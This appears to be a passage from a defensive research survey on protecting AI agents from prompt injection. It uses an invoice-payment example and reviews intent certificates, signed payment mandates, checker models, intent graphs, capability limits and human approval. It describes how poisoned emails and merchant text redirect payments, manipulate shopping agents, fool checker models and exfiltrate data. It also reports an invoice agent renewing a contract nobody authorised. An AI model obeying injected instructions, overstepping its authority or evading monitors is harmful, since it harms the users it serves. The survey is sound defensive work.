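Zhu and Wang (2026) built and tested something close to I0 in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. When a user makes a request, a server creates an intent certificate that lists the permitted and forbidden kinds of action, the data the agent may access, the largest effect its actions may have and an expiry time. Only the user's authenticated message can give a certificate its authority, so if an attachment contains an instruction to export every record, the certificate's permissions don't change.

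A certificate is valid under these conditions:

valid = request hash matches AND user and session match AND policy versions are current AND not expired AND not revoked

The server hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks each proposed action against the certificate's limits. A certificate can only restrict what the agent could already do, so even a badly written one gives it no new powers. For a request such as "find the duplicates and delete the one I approve", the server issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion once the user has chosen. I3 would be created in much the same way.

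These certificates contain hashes but no digital signature. The server that issues a certificate also stores and checks it. That is enough inside one company, but an outside bank could not verify the certificate independently.

In the main test, Zhu and Wang ran 34 artificial tasks three times on each of three open-weight models, which wrote the certificates and proposed the actions. The system completed no unsafe actions in the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, but in 40 of them the server accepted an unsafe draft for a person to review. The system finished none of the 108 legitimate trials without review. It produced a usable draft in 36 of them, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed tool call.

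The zero is weak evidence for the certificates, because the main test had no comparison without them and the underlying server already turned risky actions into drafts. In a separate scripted test of 176 tasks, the server allowed no unsafe action to complete even without certificates. Adding certificates written by the researchers did remove the unjustified tools and unsafe drafts that the server alone had let through, so the enforcement worked when the certificate was right.

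Certificates written by models were often wrong about the details. In a pilot, the same three models correctly identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 percent of requests, but the exact data it could touch in only 18 to 58 percent. Such a model would usually recognise that Maya wants to pay invoices but might well leave out "this week's". In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the action went beyond the request and the certificate's limit was missing or weak.

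Newer models would probably write fewer malformed calls and more precise limits. Stricter code could help too. When Zhu and Wang rescored the same trials with tighter rules, the unsafe drafts fell from 40 to none, but the useful ones also fell from 36 to 15. They had written those rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might work less well on new tasks.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, applies signed records to shopping. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, released in April 2026, which uses signed authorisations called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the user authorised the payment.

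If the user is present, the merchant signs the final basket. Both mandates then include the hash of that signed basket, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different purchase. A separate program called the trusted surface shows the user what the mandates contain and gets their consent before the mandates are signed.

If the user won't be present for the purchase, AP2 uses pairs of records that resemble I0 and I1. The user approves an open mandate, which sets limits and names the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate that refers to the open one. The merchant and the payment companies check that the closed mandate stays within the open mandate's limits.

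AP2 is for shopping, but the same structure would suit Maya's invoices. Her open mandate could name her suppliers, a maximum total and this Friday as the last day. The payment agent could then sign a closed mandate for invoice 17, but any mandate it signed for a payment next month would be invalid.

A copied mandate still has a valid signature, so signing alone wouldn't stop someone from submitting the payment for invoice 17 twice. Researchers found such attacks on version 0.1, and version 0.2 added defences. Each closed mandate should authorise only one payment, while an open mandate can cover several, as Maya would need, as long as the total stays within its limits.

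### From the preview to the signature

Aviv and colleagues write that an attacker may try to get a user's valid signature on a record that differs from what the screen showed. The record might contain a hidden charge, a different product or a longer list of permitted merchants. For example, Maya might see "Pay invoice 17: 4,200 euros" while the record she signs makes the payment monthly.

The consequences are worst where payments cannot be reversed. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, points out that a finalised blockchain transaction is permanent and that whoever holds the signing key controls the assets. It proposes a standard format for stating a transaction's goal unambiguously, and a second record of the policy decision that allowed the transaction.

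An unambiguous format matters because a signature protects only the data it covers. If Maya's signature covered only the payee and the amount, an attacker could still change "once" to "monthly". The software should therefore put every field into one fixed form, called a canonical record, and sign a hash of the whole record. Any later change to the payee, amount, frequency or stated origin would then invalidate the signature.

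Before signing, an attacker could still show Maya one record and send another to be signed. The signature on the second record would be valid. To prevent this, the program that creates the preview must build it from the canonical record and pass that same record on for signing. In AP2, the trusted surface does this. Aviv and colleagues assume that it doesn't run on a language model, but they treat accurate display as a requirement that an implementation may fail to meet. A summary written by Maya's planning agent would be a poor substitute, because that agent has read the stranger's email.

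Zhu and Wang's server has a similar safeguard for risky actions. It previews what an action would do, ties the preview to a hash of the action's details, and rejects the action if those details later change.

### Valid signatures on manipulated choices

A signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the person or agent who issued it was free of influence. I1 is an example. Invoice 17 falls within Maya's request, the payment agent signed the order, and nobody altered it afterwards. The money still goes to the stranger's account because the false account number was in the record before anyone signed it.

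*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's security document as saying that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". AP2 instead relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published the first attacks on the protocol. They built a shopping assistant that followed AP2 and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Text controlled by a merchant made the assistant rank that merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted what the user had asked for. In a second attack, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in two of ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout. The test was small and used a single shopping task.

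Louck and colleagues ran a larger one on Google's unmodified sample software for version 0.2. All three attacks in the table came through merchant-controlled text. The last column describes A-VIP, a set of extra checks the researchers designed.

| What the agent did | Success rate | Response of A-VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up another customer's payment details | 90% of 50 trials | Blocks it by never letting the agent name the account |
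| Built a basket that differed from the products or prices on display | 56% of 50 trials | Rejects the basket |
| Chose the dearer of two suitable products after reading a false claim | 73.3% of 90 trials | Accepts the basket but asks the user to confirm the extra cost |

The last rate comes from a newer model than the first two, so the three rates can't be used to rank the attacks. The rates are high because the researchers improved the wording over several rounds, with the first attack starting at 32 percent and the second at 14 percent. Google accepted the leak of payment details as a bug of moderate severity.

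A-VIP stops the second attack by also recording what the agent saw. The software saves each product and price when the merchant displays it, then compares the final basket with that saved copy. This comparison doesn't require interpreting the merchant's text. In the tests, it caught every kind of altered basket without rejecting a legitimate one.

The limits in the mandates also stopped many attacks when they were filled in. Louck and colleagues applied a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount to the results of attacks on 27 models. The list would have stopped all 634 redirected payments, and the maximum would have stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither would have stopped the 597 unwanted extras, which left the total unchanged. But Google's sample agent for users who are present leaves its limits empty, and the software treats an empty list as having no violations. Maya's I0 would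 be just as weak if it contained only "pay invoices".

The checks on the record could not detect the third attack, because the merchant had displayed the product, the price was correct and the basket matched the display. They rejected none of the 68 baskets that resulted from successful attacks. A-VIP's rule about extra cost flagged all 68, since each contained a more expensive product than necessary. The rule also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where the user had set one. It would miss an attack by a merchant who charged the same as everyone else, and it helps only if the user reads the question.

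The false claim succeeded in 23 to 73 percent of trials on the 17 Google models, 41 percent on GPT-5.5 and 1.2 percent on Claude Opus 5. Claude often declined to recommend the unfamiliar product or checked its availability with the merchant. A comparable agent in Maya's office might phone the supplier about the new account number, but a signed record would not make it do so.

Signed records can still help after a loss. Louck and colleagues describe Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a proof of what a customer authorised, for use in disputes after a transaction. An AP2 basket doesn't show whether the customer wanted the product or a merchant's text led the agent to it. The "derived from" field in I1 would add part of that history, showing that Maya asked for the invoice to be paid and that an outside email supplied the account number.

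## The case for checking every action against the user's request

The record for I2 shows that the request for automatic payment came from an outside email, but a further check is needed to decide whether setting up the payment would serve Maya. Some researchers make that check the main defence. They think a goal's source matters less than whether the resulting action helps the user. Maya asked her assistant to pay this week's invoices, so a monthly transfer to a stranger doesn't serve her, whether the idea came from an email, a tool description, a poisoned memory or the planning agent's own mistake.

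*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to get the steps for making spaghetti carbonara from a menu. A line hidden in the menu's footer tells the agent to give instructions and costs for every dish. A filter looking for harmful text would probably let the line through, but the line still makes the agent do something the user didn't ask for.

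Checking the purpose of an action can also be more permissive than checking its source. If a user asks an assistant to complete her to-do list, the tasks come from a tool result. An agent that took no instructions from tool results could not do them, but one that checked each action against the user's request could pay the electricity bill on the list.

### Task Shield's test of contribution

Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. The user's instructions become a list of goals. The model then scores every other instruction, and every tool call the agent proposes, from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal:

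C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

Here e is the instruction or tool call, and t₁ to tₙ are the user's goals. Looking up free rooms scores high if the user wants to book a room. Searching recent files for a budget that the user wants to share gets a middling score, because it is a sensible attempt that may fail. If the user asked the agent to email Alice, a call that emails Bob scores 0.

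A total of zero counts as misaligned. The software then blocks the tool call and sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong and a reminder of the user's goals. If a tool result contains the misaligned instruction, the agent still receives the result, but with a warning. The zero threshold is lenient because an attacker's action passes if the model judges that it contributes at all to the user's goals.

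With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.7 to 2.1 percent. Jia and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate, but when there was no attack, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the shield (73.2 percent) than without it (69.1 percent). Attacks still succeeded most often in banking, at 6.25 percent, possibly because an attacker's payment can look much like the user's own.

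These results are from 2024, with one run per task and models from a single company. The checking model reads the conversation, including tool results, so the attacker's text reaches it too.

### Checkers that don't read the outside text

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's AlignmentCheck as an experimental part of an open-source security system that Meta uses in its own products. Each time the agent selects an action, a separate language model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the new action, but not the tool results. If the model classifies the action as misaligned, the software can stop the agent.

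The agent's reasoning is useful because it often explains an action, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", but it can also repeat the attacker's claims. In one test, a user had asked for Halloween supplies, and a search result contained instructions to start over and list some saved flats. The agent reasoned that the user had changed their request. All six Llama models the researchers tried as checkers still flagged the action because they could compare it with the original request, though the smallest gave a muddled reason about product searches.

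On Meta's own benchmark of 600 scenarios, half of them attacks, the best checker caught over 83 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of harmless cases. On logged AgentDojo runs from ten models, it cut attack success from 17.6 to 2.9 percent. It also cut the share of tasks the agents completed from 47.7 to 43.1 percent, a loss of about one in ten. Some smaller models used as checkers blocked far more legitimate work.

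Chennabasappa and colleagues instruct the checker to allow an action when in doubt, and to allow anything related to the user's goal even if it doesn't directly serve it. This reduces false alarms but helps an attacker whose goal resembles the user's. For example, if the user's goal is to pay suppliers, these instructions tell the checker to allow a standing payment to a supplier because the two are related.

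*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model in Google's Chrome browser that checks each action after the main model has planned it. The critic receives even less information, only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't use a malicious page to instruct it directly. The critic can veto an action and send feedback to the planner, which then tries another plan or, after repeated failures, returns control to the user. A variant of the critic checks whether a new website is relevant before the agent opens it.

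Parker gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate for the critic. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same metadata-only design eight months later and also gives neither rate.

### Instructions the model means to follow

IntentGuard examines the model's plans before the model acts. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* that a malicious instruction fails if the model ignores it. A professor's email about handing in homework is full of instructions, but an assistant reading it for another purpose may not follow any of them, in which case flagging the email would be pointless.

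In one defence, the model lists the instructions it intends to follow, once when it starts reasoning and again when it finishes. Ordinary software then finds the passage in the input that matches each instruction. If the passage is in untrusted text, the software either asks the user to confirm the instruction or masks the passage and runs the model again.

This makes the decision depend on the source again, because IntentGuard treats every instruction from untrusted text as malicious, even one that would help the user. For tasks such as completing the to-do items in an email, Kang and colleagues want the user to mark the relevant text as trusted. Maya might have to do that for every invoice, since "please pay 4,200 euros" is also an instruction.

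IntentGuard raised no false alarms in attack-free runs on two benchmarks with two open-weight models. Utility fell in only one of the four benchmark-model combinations, from 84 to 81 percent. IntentGuard cut the success rate of the strongest attack in the tests, which adapted to the defence, from at least 72 percent to between 8.5 and 10.9 percent.

The same model reads the poisoned text and writes the list, so the list can be incomplete. In one set of attacks, the model listed and carried out 19.3 percent of the instructions, and carried out another 10.9 percent without listing them. More than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from its list.

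### A graph of what the request needs

A checker can also compare each action with a plan drawn up in advance. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a language model write this plan from the user's request and the list of available tools, before any tool returns a result. The result is an intent graph, which the paper defines as

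G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R)

The table explains the five parts and shows what they might contain for Maya's request.

| Part | Meaning | In Maya's office |
|---|---|---|
| V | The goals that the request involves | Find this week's invoices, read them, pay them |
| E | Which goals must come before others | Find and read an invoice before paying it |
| Λ | The tools allowed for each goal | Inbox search for finding, single payment for paying |
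| Π | Limits on the values in a tool call | The payment date must fall in this week |
| R | Whether the agent may repeat a goal | Yes, because there are several invoices |

Unlike CaMeL, this design lets the agent read everything and choose its own next step. Ordinary code compares each tool call with the graph and blocks or flags calls that don't fit. The median comparison takes 5.7 millionths of a second. The request for automatic payment fails because no goal in Maya's graph allows the tool for standing payments.

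Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o and counted an attack as stopped if the audit flagged its first malicious call. Attack success fell from 45.7 to 3.3 percent, but the audit also flagged at least one call in 40 percent of the tasks without an attack. The list of allowed tools alone cut attack success to 10.2 percent. The rules about order added relatively little protection for the number of false alarms they caused.

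Dropping the audit's ordering rules and exempting lookups of the user's own data reduced the share of legitimate tasks with a blocked call from 31.1 to 8.8 percent. With those changes, 4.3 percent of attacks still got a harmful call past the audit. A reasoning model that reviewed the calls flagged by this lighter audit cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. About a fifth of legitimate tasks still contained a flagged call.

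A replay can't show whether a live agent would get round a blocked call, or whether it would recover and finish the user's task. Shavit tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but the unprotected agent followed the injected instruction in none of 20 runs, so there was nothing for the audit to prevent. The results therefore describe protection for older agents that are more easily misled. Even for those agents, a much simpler defence held attack success to 6.5 percent without losing utility, by having a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts.

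### The agent's job as the standard

A request can match every action and still be wrong for the agent. If a colleague of Maya's asks the invoice assistant to plan a holiday, booking a hotel serves that request perfectly. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, therefore compare behaviour with the purpose for which the company deployed the agent. They write that purpose down in an Intent Profile with five parts:

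P = (purpose, function, tool, data, boundary)

Each agent's profile covers its mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may draw on, and what it must refuse or refer to someone else. A language model writes the profile once for each agent, using company policy, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these sources conflict, company policy takes precedence over the role description, and the role description over the configuration.

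The Microsoft researchers used the profile both before and after the agent acts. The early detector receives the profile, the request, the conversation and any tool results. On 887 artificial cases, its average F1 score across four kinds of interaction was 79 percent with the profile, up from 45 percent when it received the same background as raw documents. Most of the gain came from harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as the holiday request. A different tool uses the profile to rewrite or block unsuitable input. In a simulation, the agent fully completed 91 percent of legitimate requests with this tool, down from 97 percent without it.

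The later detector examines the whole run, including tool results, changes to files or accounts, and the final answer. It can report a bad payment but can't prevent it. Copty and colleagues compared it with AlignmentCheck on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs. They used GPT-4o for both and adapted AlignmentCheck to give a score instead of a yes or no.

| Measure | AlignmentCheck | Detector with Intent Profile |
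|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Successful attacks flagged (recall) | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 95.9% | 75.9% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. The profile-based detector did better on that measure, but a company has to choose a score at which to raise the alarm. At the midpoint of the scale, the precision figures imply that AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the runs without a successful attack, and the profile-based detector about 9 percent. A stricter cut-off would reduce the second figure. Nearly all of those runs contained failed attacks and only 97 contained no attack, so the rates for ordinary office work could be quite different.

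### A hundred false alarms for each catch

Attacks are common in benchmarks and presumably rare in most offices. Suppose the agents in Maya's company take 10,000 actions a day, and one of them is poisoned. A check catches 95 percent of poisoned actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- Expected catches per day: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- Expected false alarms per day: 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

That is about 100 false alarms for each real catch, so fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are correct. The check is no worse than AlignmentCheck was in Copty and colleagues' comparison, where 96 percent of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct because nearly a quarter of the runs contained a successful attack.

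Small error rates also add up within a task. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

The effect of an alarm depends on how the software responds. If it sends the action back to the planner, as Chrome does, a false alarm may delay the task by only a few seconds. If it asks a person every time, somebody in the company gets 100 questions a day, nearly all about legitimate work. That person could then approve the poisoned action carelessly, as Kolluri and colleagues warn, even though the check had caught it.

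Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would leave ten false alarms a day. Checking fewer actions can help even more. If only 300 of the 10,000 actions could do lasting harm and the software checked just those, the original 1 percent rate would produce three false alarms a day. The catch rate would stay the same as long as the poisoned action was one of the 300.

### When to force a check

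Shavit's exemption for lookups supports this kind of selection. When the audit ignored calls that only read the user's own mail, files or accounts, the rate at which attacks succeeded at their harmful step didn't change. But when the full audit also ignored calls that fetch web pages, that rate rose from 2.0 to 5.8 percent, because a web address can carry private data to an attacker. A company therefore has to check what each tool can do before exempting it, even if the tool is described as reading.

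The software, rather than the agent, should force a check at three points.

When an agent forms a new goal of its own, such as "pay this sender automatically", the software can compare it with Maya's words before the planning agent adopts it. That single check stops all the steps that would follow. The software must first notice the new goal, which is easier if agents have to record their goals before acting on them.

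At a hand-off, the payment agent receives its task from the planning agent. If the checker treats that task as the user's request, a monthly transfer will match it exactly. Maya's original words therefore have to be passed along with the task, and the checker has to compare each action with them. AgentDojo, which supplied many of the results above, gives each task to a single agent, so those results provide little evidence about hand-offs.

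A check just before an action that is hard to undo is the last chance to catch a goal that earlier checks missed. A slower check, or a question to the user, is also most worthwhile at this point. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list, and before the agent signs in with a stored password. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, so that safeguard may partly depend on a model recognising when to pause. Berschadski adds contracts and mass emails to the actions that need approval.

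### What the checker should see

Critics object that a checker built from a language model can be fooled by the same text as the agent. If the checker reads the stranger's email, that email can contain a false explanation of why automatic payment is part of Maya's request. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is vulnerable to attacks designed against the checker. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn of the same danger for AlignmentCheck, since the agent's reasoning may repeat text the agent has read, and suggest screening that reasoning with a separate detector. Tests with fixed attacks are a poor measure of this weakness because those attacks were written to fool the agent, not the checker.

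The Chrome design addresses this objection most directly. A checker that sees only the user's request and the proposed action never reads the email. The attacker's words can still reach it through the action, for example in the reference line of a payment. Shavit tells the reviewing model to treat such values as untrusted data, but accepts that a carefully written one might still affect its decision.

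With this narrower view, the checker can't tell whether an invoice exists, whether the amount matches it or where an account number came from. It also has to guess more when a request is vague or refers to something else. If Maya asks the assistant to complete her to-do list, the checker sees a payment to the electricity company but not the list, so it can't tell whether the payment belongs there.

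In the invoice example, both kinds of checker have a good chance of stopping the automatic payment. "Pay this week's supplier invoices" and "create a monthly transfer" differ enough for the Chrome design to veto the action without seeing the email. The wider checker could veto it too, unless the email's text swayed its decision.

The changed account number is much harder to catch. The narrow checker would compare Maya's request with an order to pay 4,200 euros to one of her suppliers, which looks like exactly what she asked for. It would have no earlier account number to check against, so any reason to veto this payment would apply equally to every honest one.

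A checker that also reads the email and the results of earlier searches might detect that the number has changed, but only if the agent had already looked up a previous payment or the supplier's record. The email could also explain the change with a believable story about a new bank. Paying the supplier does serve Maya's request, so a checker that tests only whether an action serves the request could detect the new number and still approve the payment.

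A third arrangement gives the checker trusted facts but not the email. Ordinary code could compare the account number with the list of known payees and report a mismatch to the checker. But that code would already have detected the problem, so it could prompt Maya for confirmation without using a language model.

An Intent Profile could supply the missing rule, for example that the invoice assistant may pay only accounts already in the supplier records. The profiles that Copty and colleagues used on AgentDojo included limits on where the values in a tool call may come from. To apply such a rule before making a payment, the software still needs to know where the account number came from, so checking the action's purpose relies on a source label or a trusted list.

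## The case for assuming compromise and limiting the damage

A list of known payees stops an agent from paying a stranger's account, even if the stranger's email has completely misled it. Some security specialists want limits like this to be the main defence. They expect an agent to adopt a poisoned goal sooner or later, however its text is marked and whatever model checks its actions, so they focus on limiting the harm it could then do. For example, Maya's payment agent can't be tricked into creating a standing payment if it has no function for creating one.

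### The difference from SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, published an argument for this view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns developers against treating prompt injection like a flaw they already know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command so that the database never runs them as one.

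A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may obey that sentence instead of scoring the CV. Marking the data or training the model to give it less authority imposes a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

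This argument applies only to the model, and a system built around a model can do better. CaMeL comes close to a parameterised query by keeping outside text away from the planning model, and David C cites it as an early example of protection through design. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data to distinguish them from instructions inside the model, but the model still has to learn to use that distinction.

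David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only make attacks on a model less likely and less harmful. He suggests that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. OpenAI, which trains its models to rank their sources, accepts much of this. It describes prompt injection as an open challenge and says an attack on a browser agent could in theory do as much as the user can, including sending money. According to the news site The Decoder, the company also admits that deterministic security guarantees are "challenging".

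### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that a failing grade in web security, and Willison later said the same of 99 percent. An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

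1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 1 percent of the time, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making a model ten times as robust means the attacker needs about ten times as many emails for the same chance of success.

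Real attempts are rarely independent. For the paid attackers in Guo and colleagues' test of a trained model, the formula predicts success on about 19 percent of tasks (52 attempts at 0.4 percent each), but they succeeded on 11.7 percent, probably because their successes clustered on the easier tasks. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Maya's company might notice fifty strange invoices from one sender, but it wouldn't see those attempts if the attacker had practised on another copy of the same assistant.

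### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. His example is a GitHub tool that could read public bug reports (which anyone can write), open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

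Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent far less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that began rolling out more widely in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. Malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the setting because its mechanisms don't depend on an AI model that an attacker could mislead. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users robustly against determined attackers.

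An exception to such a limit can be enough to defeat it. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude assistant to addresses that came from the user or from a search, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception.

The trifecta describes the theft of data, and a monthly transfer to a stranger doesn't require any secret to leave Maya's company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case because it widens two of the three conditions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

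- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the same choices apply to Maya's invoices.

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | Maya's invoices |
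|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders | The agent reads only invoices that staff have already accepted |
| B | Works in a test environment without real data | The agent practises on sample invoices and a dummy bank account |
| C | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The agent prepares a payment list, and Maya pays |

In Maya's assistant, the mail-reading agent has property A and the payment agent has B and C. This division satisfies the rule only if the format of the report passed between them leaves no room for a new goal. If the mail-reading agent writes its report in ordinary sentences, the report can include the stranger's request, and the payment agent then has all three properties.

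### Two restrictive design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and their six patterns are for agents with narrower jobs.

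The action-selector pattern keeps the results of actions from reaching the model. The model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list, and ordinary software carries them out. Maya's list might contain "show unpaid invoices" and "pay approved invoices due this week". The model would never read the stranger's email, so the email couldn't influence it. But developers would have to foresee every useful action, and some other program would have to read the invoices. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to an assistant that searches a user's files, they find that the assistant loses most of the benefit of having a language model.

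In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document. The pattern forbids that model from doing anything harmful and prevents one document from affecting how the system treats another. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among her files and email them to the accounting department. With an ordinary agent, one malicious file could redirect the whole task and send other files to the attacker. Under map-reduce, the model that reads a file can output only whether it is an invoice, and a later step collects and sends the matching files. At most, the malicious file is counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a convincing invoice.

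Maya's mail-reading agent could work this way if it returned only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount for each email, with ordinary code checking the format. Its output would then have no field for an instruction such as "pay this sender automatically". The stranger could still supply a false amount or a real supplier's number. The pattern also suits only work that can be done one document at a time, so it would be little use for a disputed invoice whose explanation is spread over six emails.

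### Limits on Maya's payment agent

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer knows that some customers will lie, so its software caps refunds. OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble this deception. Filters that look for malicious text usually miss them, because detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie.

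OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) advised companies to place each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. For Maya, that means setting limits in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions. The amounts in this table are examples.

| Limit in the payment system | What happens to the stranger's email | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No function for standing payments | The agent can't set up the monthly transfer | The stranger can send another invoice next month |
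| Known payees only | The agent can't pay the new account | The agent could pay a known supplier too much, or pay the wrong one |
| At most 5,000 euros per payment and 20,000 per week | The 4,200 euro invoice is under the cap, so this limit alone doesn't stop it | The company could lose up to 20,000 euros a week |

The weekly total matters because an attacker can split a large sum. Ten invoices for 4,200 euros each would pass the limit on single payments and cost the company 42,000 euros. The weekly total caps the loss at 20,000 euros a week, however many attacks succeed. None of these limits depends on anybody knowing where a goal came from. They also limit the loss from honest mistakes, such as paying a quotation as if it were an invoice.

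David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger can send Maya's company an invoice and ask for payment, but can't make a payment. Under the rule, an agent that has read the email could only put the invoice in a queue.

An agent can stay within its caps and payee list and still do something it wasn't authorised to do. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI would have the agent refer any new commitment for independent approval, and prefers permissions that expire to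 lasting ones. Maya could let her agent pay supplier invoices only until Friday, so that the payment system would enforce the limit in "this week's".

### Approval by habit

When an agent needs more power, these designs usually fall back on asking a person to approve. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before each command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests.

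Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

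Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic check to replace these requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Maya would. Each tester also saw one dangerous command, so those who saw it after 50 requests were different people from those who saw it early. Some of the decline may have arisen because people who click quickly get through more requests. Even so, the result weakens the case for any design that relies on a person to stop a poisoned action. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, assumed in their comparison of labelled agents that people would stop every malicious action put to them.

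The automatic check, called auto mode, uses a separate model to review each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring a person's approval for every action would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent.

People may review an agent's actions better if it asks for approval less often and asks about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. But users can reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so this doesn't show that they are better at spotting dangerous plans than dangerous commands.

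Careful people can also approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the reason for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people without technical training can't understand many commands, and that an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent. Even a vigilant user may miss a hidden leak unless the software can trace which data influenced the action. Checking is harder when the agent reads the request aloud instead of displaying it.

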